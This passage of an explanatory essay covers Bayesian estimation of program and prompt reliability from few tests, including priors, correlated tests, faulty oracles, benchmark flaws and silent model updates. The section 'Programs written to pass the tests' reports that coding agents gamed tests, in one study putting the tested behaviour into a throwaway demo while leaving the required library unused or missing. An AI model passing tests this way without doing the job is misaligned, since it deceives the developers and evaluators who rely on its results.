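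In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extended the method to mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, with weights estimated from the data. Using five attempts per problem, they predicted how often a model would succeed 60 times in a row, along with a measure based on pass@k for up to 60 attempts. On one set of mathematics competitions, the average error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 12.9 when each problem's observed success rate was treated as exact. On 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7. Direct counting was more accurate when there were already as many attempts as the prediction covered.

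In 95% of these fits, a single Beta distribution scored best on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. More complicated shapes are hard to detect from short records, so this result doesn't show that one Beta describes every population of programs.

Tironi and colleagues also fit the distribution of success rates across different prompts for the same questions, which is closer to what someone testing a new prompt needs. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU had 100 prompts for each set of questions. With only 300 answers, or about three per prompt, the fitted distribution differed from the real one by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for a rival method that used the same answers. A developer with a hundred old prompts may therefore get a useful prior even if each was tested only a few times. But these prompts were all written for the same job, so the result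 doesn't show how well a prior transfers to a different job.

A shared prior helps less when each program has more test results. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* fitted one Beta prior across its 57 mathematics problems, with 24 attempts at each, to forecast how many of 171 longer attempts would succeed. The average error was 5.92 with the prior and 5.94 without it.

Empirical Bayes treats the fitted α and β as exact, which makes the prior too confident when there are few earlier programs. A hierarchical model instead gives α and β a prior distribution and averages over their plausible values. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes such models as a compromise between analysing every case separately and assuming that all cases have the same success rate. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, offers a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations, where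 results often come in nested groups and tests of the most advanced systems are expensive.

### What short records leave open

Collecting more earlier programs doesn't make up for running only a few tests on each. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n tests per program determine only the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θⁿ, however many programs there are. After seeing three passes, a tester needs the average of θ⁴ to calculate the probability that the next run passes, and the average of θ¹⁰⁰³ to calculate the probability that the next thousand all pass. Three tests per earlier program determine neither average unless the tester assumes a shape for the prior.

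For example, suppose a company has tested a huge number of earlier programs three times each, and equal numbers passed none, one, two and all three tests. A uniform prior on the success rate predicts these equal shares, but so does a population in which one sixth of the programs always pass, one sixth always fail and the other two thirds pass each test with probability 1/2. In that population, the share that passes all three tests is 1/6 + 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/4, and the other three shares are also 1/4.

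| Population of earlier programs | Next run succeeds after three passes | Next 1,000 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80% | 0.4% |
| Perfect, useless or right half the time | 83% | 67% |

The two populations give nearly the same probability that a program passes its next run, but very different probabilities that it passes the next thousand. Testing more programs three times each could never distinguish them. With a fourth test per program, the company could estimate the chance of passing the next run by counting how often programs that passed the first three tests also passed the fourth, without assuming any shape for the prior. To do the same for the next thousand runs, it would need 1,003 tests per program.

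Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty using real data from Llama-3 models, which had made 10,000 attempts at each problem. They examined how well 16 attempts per problem determine the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail. Across four sets of results, the highest chance consistent with the 16-attempt records was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A fitted Beta prior came fairly close in three sets, overstating the chance by 4.5% to 29% beyond the plausible range. In the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it understated the chance by a factor of at least 85. The model solved all but one of those problems in more than a fifth of its attempts, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000, and the smooth Beta curve did not capture that exception.

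Adding a point mass to the prior can help when there is reason to expect one. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, found that extra probability at zero was especially informative where many programming tasks had success probabilities near zero. A tester of deployed programs could similarly add extra probability at θ = 1 and estimate its size from long test records.

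### When similar wording hides different success rates

Both RAP and empirical Bayes assume that the new program is similar to the old ones. RAP measures this similarity partly by wording, which can mislead. Zheng and colleagues found that chemistry and engineering questions were very similar as text, but that prompts' success rates were distributed quite differently in the two domains.

Suppose a prompt is right on half of all engineering questions, but RAP retrieves chemistry questions on which similar programs are right 80% of the time. After five passes in ten tests, RAP estimates a success rate of 0.74. After 20 passes in 40 tests, its estimate is still 0.65. The uniform prior gives 0.50 in both cases. Zheng and colleagues say that step 4 reduces the risk of this kind of error, but in this example the cap of 40 applies to every component, so step 4 has no effect.

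When tests are few, an inaccurate prior can still be better than a uniform one. For a prompt with a true success rate of 0.7, a prior of strength 40 centered on the retrieved programs' average gives a smaller typical error after three tests than the uniform prior does, if that average is within about 19 percentage points of the true rate. After 40 tests, the average has to be within about 12 points.

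A shared prior fitted to many tasks has the same weakness. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task and 80% on another. Its average success rate is 35% if three quarters of the tasks are the harder kind, but 65% if three quarters are the easier kind, although the agent hasn't changed. Changing the agent can also change the distribution. Tironi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, which found that methods for predicting benchmark scores from a few questions rarely beat the plain average on a random sample when the new model was stronger than the earlier ones.

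Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they use patients from past trials to supplement a new trial's control group. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) describes a common solution, which is to mix the prior from past trials with a uniform component. The uniform component's weight is the probability, stated in advance, that the old evidence doesn't apply. If the new results conflict with the old, exact updating shifts weight to the uniform component.

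The same method would work for the engineering prompt. Suppose the tester gives the chemistry-based prior, Beta(32, 8), a weight of 80% and the uniform prior 20%. After five passes in ten tests, the weight on the chemistry-based prior falls to 62% and the estimate is 0.65. After 20 passes in 40, the weight is 17% and the estimate is 0.53, much closer to the truth than RAP's 0.65. The method uses each test result once and still lets the tester abandon a bad prior.

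The uniform component shouldn't be replaced with a distribution that looks even less informative. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), five passes in ten tests would raise the weight on the chemistry-based prior from 80% to 99%. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts nearly all its probability on success rates close to 0 or 1, so a mixed record is even less likely under it than under the chemistry-based prior. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows a related effect with normal distributions, where an extremely wide component can leave the old evidence at full weight however badly it conflicts with the new. The paper recommends choosing the component's weight and width together.

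Exact weights also can't correct a biased choice of earlier programs. Chiam and colleagues describe three past trials with response rates of 15%, 20% and 25% in their control groups. A researcher who leaves out the last one, perhaps for a plausible reason, lowers the average from 20% to 17.5% and makes the new treatment look better. Similarly, a developer who knows how the old prompts scored can raise the prior's mean by deciding that the worst ones aren't similar enough to include. To prevent this, the developer has to choose the comparison programs, or the rule for retrieving them, without looking at their scores.

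## When the tests do not represent deployment

A good prior does little to correct for unrepresentative or wrongly marked tests. The likelihood θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ is correct only if the tests are fair draws (the argument's first premise) and are marked correctly. Otherwise the calculation still produces a posterior, but it may describe the wrong quantity or be much too narrow.

### A different mix of inputs

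Suppose a tester divides the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in deployment, into categories. If category k makes up a share pₖ of the inputs and has success rate θₖ, then

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K.

Suppose the phone-number program is right on 99% of domestic numbers and 60% of foreign ones. At a company where 10% of the numbers are foreign, θ is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.95. At a company where half are foreign, θ is about 0.80, although the program is the same. If the second company tests the program on the first company's data, running more tests will narrow its estimate around 0.95 instead of 0.80.

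If the test file contains no foreign numbers, passes provide no direct evidence about them. Suppose a tester has separate uniform priors for the two categories, and 20% of deployment inputs are foreign. After 58 domestic passes, the expected success rate is 0.8 × 59/60 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.89, and more domestic passes cannot raise it above 0.90. With the same 58 passes, a tester who ignored the categories would have certified a 95% success rate.

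Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a difference of this kind in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026). They gave language models saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and asked for the hazard statements listed for each substance. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement, but failed 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. These results imply a success rate of about 66% if 80% of requests are for substances with several statements, and about 91% if only 20% are.

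Testers are often unsure of the profile as well. For a usage log of M requests, m of them in some category, Tunctürk and colleagues put the expected share of that category between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the strength of the prior in imagined requests. With s = 2 and one foreign number among five, the range is 14% to 43%, so the phone-number program's θ is between 0.93 and 0.82. With 100 foreign numbers among 500, the range is 19.9% to 20.3%, which is narrower than it should be because the formula covers only disagreement about the prior. Chance variation in which 500 requests arrived adds a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

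Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log, so they assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with one statement. For a system that takes a majority vote of three models, they put the failure probability between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they let the 20% vary between 5% and 35%, this range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They concluded that the evidence about the models limited the system's reliability claim more than the evidence about usage did.

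There was less evidence about the models than these ranges suggest. The experiment used nine substances with ten runs each, and the calculation counted every run as a separate test. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the range for the voting system became 4.8% to 40.7%. The profile is a secondary concern here mainly because the test included so few substances.

Tests can also differ from deployment in where they start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study evaluations of dangerous multi-stage tasks in which the evaluators place an AI agent in a prepared state at the start of each stage. To apply the results to deployment, the evaluators must assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a stage in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that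 the evaluation does not test it.

It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. In an example based on theirs, each day there is a 1% chance that all of an agent's attempts succeed; otherwise, they all fail. Tests on separate days correctly measure a 1% success rate at each of two stages. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both stages on the same day, but the true chance is 1 in 100, because success at one stage guarantees success at the other on the same day.

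### Tests that pass or fail together

Tests of a program can be correlated in the same way. The inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a system whose inputs change gradually may receive many of them in a row (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). One failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*).

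They describe such tests with two numbers. The failure probability is x = 1 − θ, and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n passes is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ = x, the tests are independent and this becomes (1 − x)ⁿ, or θⁿ. When λ = 1, either every test passes or every test fails, so the probability of n passes is 1 − x for any n. Three passes then provide no more evidence than one, and the uniform prior gives a mean success rate of 0.67 instead of 0.80. With only a few passes, a small doubt about independence hardly changes the estimate. A tester who thinks there is a 5% chance of complete dependence, and otherwise assumes independence, gets 0.79 after three passes.

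Possible correlation between test results matters a great deal in long tests. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who want to show that a safety system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. The assessors gave a 5% prior probability to positive correlation and another 5% to negative correlation, in which failures tend to be followed by successes. As in conservative inference with independent tests, Salako and Zhao used the worst prior consistent with those beliefs. As the system passed more tests without a failure, confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would have with independent tests, but then it peaked and fell towards zero. The possibility of negative correlation made no visible difference.

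A simpler example shows how a clean record can lower confidence. Suppose a tester considers these possibilities:

- With probability 70%, the program fails once in 100,000 runs and the tests are independent.
- With probability 25%, it fails once in 1,000 runs and the tests are independent.
- With probability 5%, it has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, but the tests all pass or all fail together.

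The table gives the probability that the program meets the target of 1 failure in 10,000. For comparison, the last column gives this probability when the 5% goes to the bad program with independent tests instead.

| Tests passed without a failure | With a 5% doubt about independence | With independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 84% | over 99.9% |
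| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

If the tests are independent, the first 10,000 passes rule out the bad program. After that, the clean record becomes evidence against the good program, which should fail about ten times in a million runs and has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all. If the tests all pass or fail together, a clean record of any length has a probability of 99.9%. A million straight passes are therefore better explained by a problem with the tests. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been unusually easy, or that the oracle may have missed the failures.

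In this example, a failure can raise confidence in the program. If one of the 100,000 tests fails and the tests around it pass, the tests can't all be passing or failing together, so the probability that the program meets the target rises from 84% to almost 100%. Salako and Zhao found a similar effect for self-driving cars, where some failures let confidence grow towards certainty while a perfect record eventually reduced it. Each extra failure still required more miles of testing, and consecutive failures required even more.

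A program that might be perfect avoids the collapse, because perfection also predicts a clean record of any length. If p is the prior probability of perfection, q the probability of positive correlation and b the target failure probability, Salako and Zhao show that the worst-case confidence rises towards

p / (p + (1 − b)q).

With p = 0.70, q = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, the limit is 93%. More passes can't raise the assessor's probability above that, because both remaining explanations predict passes equally well.

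If the bad program in the example fails in bursts of ten on average (λ = 0.9), the tester needs about ten times as many passes to rule it out, but can still do so. Confidence collapses only if the bursts are so long that the tests almost never reveal a change from success to failure. For most programs, a fault in the test equipment is a more plausible cause of such long bursts than the software itself. The tester can check the equipment directly by using it to test a program with a known fault.

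### Programs written to pass the tests

If the programmer has seen the tests, passing them no longer depends only on θ. In the extreme case, a program could store the three test strings with their answers and reject every other string. It would pass all three tests whatever its success rate, so the likelihood would be 1 for every θ and the posterior would equal the prior.

Suppose half of a programmer's programs are correct, and each faulty one gives the right output on half of all inputs. If a program passes three fresh tests, the probability that it is correct rises from 50% to 89%. But if the programmer keeps editing faulty programs until they pass the same three tests, and the edits fix nothing else, the probability stays at 50%. Knight and Leveson avoided this problem by giving each finished program a fresh set of 200 random tests.

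AI coding agents often write tests for their own code and stop when the code passes. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, compared the results of these tests with those of hidden tests. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% over all stages. That is an increase in the odds by a factor of only about 1.1. Passing a single fresh test that half of all faulty programs fail would have doubled the odds that the program was correct. After a failed stage, the code passed the hidden tests in only 24.5% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing.

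Some of these failures were mismatches in names and formats. An agent can't test for a function name it doesn't know it needs, and in 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests didn't compile with the agent's code, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong type.

*FeatureArc* can't separate the effect of seeing the tests from the effect of writing them badly. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, because they gave language models the same tasks with and without the tests. The programs had to work correctly and resist attacks, and the researchers checked them with hidden tests that covered different kinds of input and attack.

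| What the model saw | Programs that passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task description | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| The tests, before writing | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| All test failures, after writing | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |

A pass was weaker evidence when the model had seen the tests, but showing it the tests in advance also produced better programs. The number that passed both sets rose from 201 to 316, out of 465 attempts in each case. A developer who wants good code should probably show the model some tests and keep others back to check whether the code works.

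The percentages are only a rough guide, because they combine results from several models on only 31 tasks, and none of the study's adjusted comparisons between methods was statistically significant. Even the 5.6% for unseen tests includes programs that handled the visible kinds of attack but not the hidden ones. Drawing tests from only some kinds of input is another example of the profile problem.

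An agent can also satisfy the tests without doing the job. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked coding agents for a software library. When the agents could run the tests, they put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. Those passes provide almost no evidence about whether the library works.

A test or its answer may have been in a language model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. One task's hidden tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which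 the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software introduced it. Passing such a test is poor evidence of how the model will do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### Choosing among programs that did not see the tests

A developer can instead ask for a thousand programs without revealing the tests and keep one that passes. Each program still passes a fresh test with probability θ, so if the prior describes the candidates, the posterior for the chosen program is the same as if the developer had written only that one. In the earlier example of a thousand candidates for a yes/no task, a program that passed three tests had only a 7% chance of being correct because so few candidates were correct to begin with, not because of the selection.

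By contrast, the chosen program's raw score is misleading. Suppose a developer tries 50 prompts on the same ten inputs, each prompt has θ = 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. About five prompts will probably get all ten right, and there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will. If the developer reports the best prompt's score, they will claim a success rate of 100%, even though a prior that already reflects how similar the prompts are would still lead them to estimate 80%.

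The rejected candidates help to show whether the prior is right. Suppose 134 of a thousand programs pass three yes/no tests, and faulty programs answer each test correctly half the time. We would expect about 125 to pass even if none were correct, so the nine extra passes imply that only about 1% are correct. A developer who had assumed 50%, because half of their hand-written programs are correct, would have expected more than 560 to pass.

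This changes once a failed test influences the next candidate. A developer who reads the failures, rewrites the prompt and tries again on the same ten inputs is fitting the prompt to the tests, even if each version is a new program. They need fresh inputs to test the final version.

### When the marking is wrong

A test result also depends on the oracle. Let g be the false-failure rate, the chance that the oracle rejects a correct output, and let f be the false-pass rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that a test passes is then

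r = θ(1 − g) + (1 − θ)f,

and the likelihood of a passes and b failures becomes rᵃ(1 − r)ᵇ, if marking errors are independent from test to test. The table shows what this does to the uniform prior.

| Oracle | Mean θ after 3 passes | 95% lower bound after 3 passes | Chance that θ > 0.95 after 58 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.80 | 0.47 | 95% |
| g = 0.1, f = 0 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 95% |
| g = 0, f = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 91% |
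| g = 0.1, f = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 81% |

False failures alone don't weaken the evidence from a clean record, because they reduce every program's chance of passing by the same factor. But they make a failure weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose a program is equally likely to be perfect or right half the time, and it passes three tests and then fails one. With a perfect oracle, the failure proves that the program is faulty. If the oracle rejects 5% of correct outputs, the failure only lowers the probability that the program is perfect from 89% to 43%.

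The tests determine only r, however many there are. Suppose 86% of them pass. If f = 0 and g could be anything from 0 to 0.1, then θ lies between 0.86 and 0.96. If instead g = 0 and f could be anything from 0 to 0.1, θ lies between 0.84 and 0.86. When a program is usually right, false failures distort the estimate more than false passes, because there are more correct outputs for the oracle to reject. To narrow the range, the tester has to check some of the marks by hand.

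SWE-bench Verified shows both kinds of error. An agent attempting its tasks is like a prompt program whose inputs are problem reports and whose oracle is each task's hidden tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description, so a correct fix without that function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description.

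These percentages aren't estimates of g, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and flawed tests cause failures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check all 500 tasks for tests that would reject a reasonable fix. Both flagged the same 23% of the tasks. The 30 best agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. After a language model loosened the tests on the flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously rejected fixes passed. Counting those fixes as correct would raise each agent's score by 6.6 to 12 percentage points.

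Some of those fixes may still be wrong, because a looser test also lets bad fixes through. As a check, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, and 29% of the rejected fixes passed. The gap between 29% and 61% is good evidence that many of the original failures were false, but it doesn't show exactly how many.

False passes are also common. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for the same benchmark, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed, or about 20%. In one task, the program has to send a password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 fixes passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

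That 20% is the share of passes that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong fixes that pass. The stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. If they mark every fix correctly and the original tests never reject a correct one, then θ = 0.622 and

f = (0.788 − 0.622) / (1 − 0.622) = 0.44.

So the original tests would have accepted almost half of that agent's wrong fixes.

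The two kinds of error can cancel out in the overall pass rate. With θ = 0.7, g = 0.1 and f = 0.4, which are roughly in line with these studies, the observed pass rate is 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75, close to the true success rate. But 16% of the passing fixes are wrong and 28% of the failing ones are correct. The tests therefore give a good estimate of the agent's overall success rate but are much less reliable for deciding whether to use a particular fix.

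The replacement benchmark had faulty tests too. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict and others checked too little. Whether a pass is false also depends on what the task includes. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave agents extra constraints along with each problem, and tested separately whether a fix solved the problem and whether it met the constraints. Of 644 fixes that solved the problem, 221 (34%) violated a constraint.

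When a language model writes both the programs and the tests, either may be wrong. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) use Bayes' rule to infer together which programs and which tests are correct. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, while a wrong program passes a correct test with one unknown probability and a wrong test with another. The shares of correct programs and correct tests are also unknown. With a Beta prior on each of these four quantities, the posterior probability that a given set of programs and tests is the correct one is proportional to a product of four Beta functions.

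In their example, the task is to add two numbers, and there are four programs and five tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Program 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Program 3 passes the most tests, but tests 4 and 5 have the wrong answers, and programs 1 and 2 are correct. With uniform priors and the assumption that at least one program is correct, Bayes' rule gives programs 1 and 2 each an 88% chance of being correct, and program 3 only 5%. Programs 1 and 2 agree with each other, which would be unlikely if both were wrong.

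On code and tests from real language models, a practical version of this method with better-chosen priors beat the best existing rule by up to 50% in relative terms when few programs were correct, and by up to 12% on average. The method relies on wrong programs failing independently. Ron and colleagues' coding agents repeated the same geometric mistake in many programs, and those programs would agree with each other as correct ones do.

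### When the program or its surroundings change

Even a fair and correctly marked test record applies only to the program that produced it. Companies usually run prompts on a model hosted by someone else, and that model is part of the prompt program. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a hosted model's weights, safety rules or servers without changing the address or version name that customers use. Developers normally choose when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software library, and can test it first.

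*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. At the provider Fireworks, the checks detected changes at a rate of 2.2 per model per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, a model tested today has about a 42% chance of changing within three months. Many of these changes may have little effect on θ, but the customer can't tell from the old test results. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes the same problem for regulators, who may be reading an evaluation of a system that the provider no longer serves.

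After an undisclosed change, the old test results are no longer direct evidence about the new program, but the tester can still use them to set its prior. Suppose a prompt has passed 58 tests, which under a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that its success rate θ exceeds 0.95. The tester then learns of an update, thinks there is a 90% chance that it left θ unchanged, and goes back to the uniform prior for the other 10%. That probability drops from 95% to 86%. Six fresh passes bring it back to 95%, whereas a tester who discarded the old results would need another 58.

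The tester has to notice the update first. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and checks whether the probabilities the model assigns to it have shifted. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a small set of benchmark questions. A shift shows that something has changed but not whether the prompt now works better or worse, so it is a reason to run new tests. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend repeating their assessment whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of inputs changes.

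Code that nobody edits has an advantage here because no provider can suddenly replace it, but its test record still depends on its surroundings. Upgrading the interpreter or a library can change what the same code does, and OpenAI mentions tests that fail only because the operating system or Python version is different. The inputs can also change. If a country adds a digit to its phone numbers, a regular expression that handled every string correctly last year will start rejecting valid ones, and its thousands of earlier passes will be no evidence about the new numbers.
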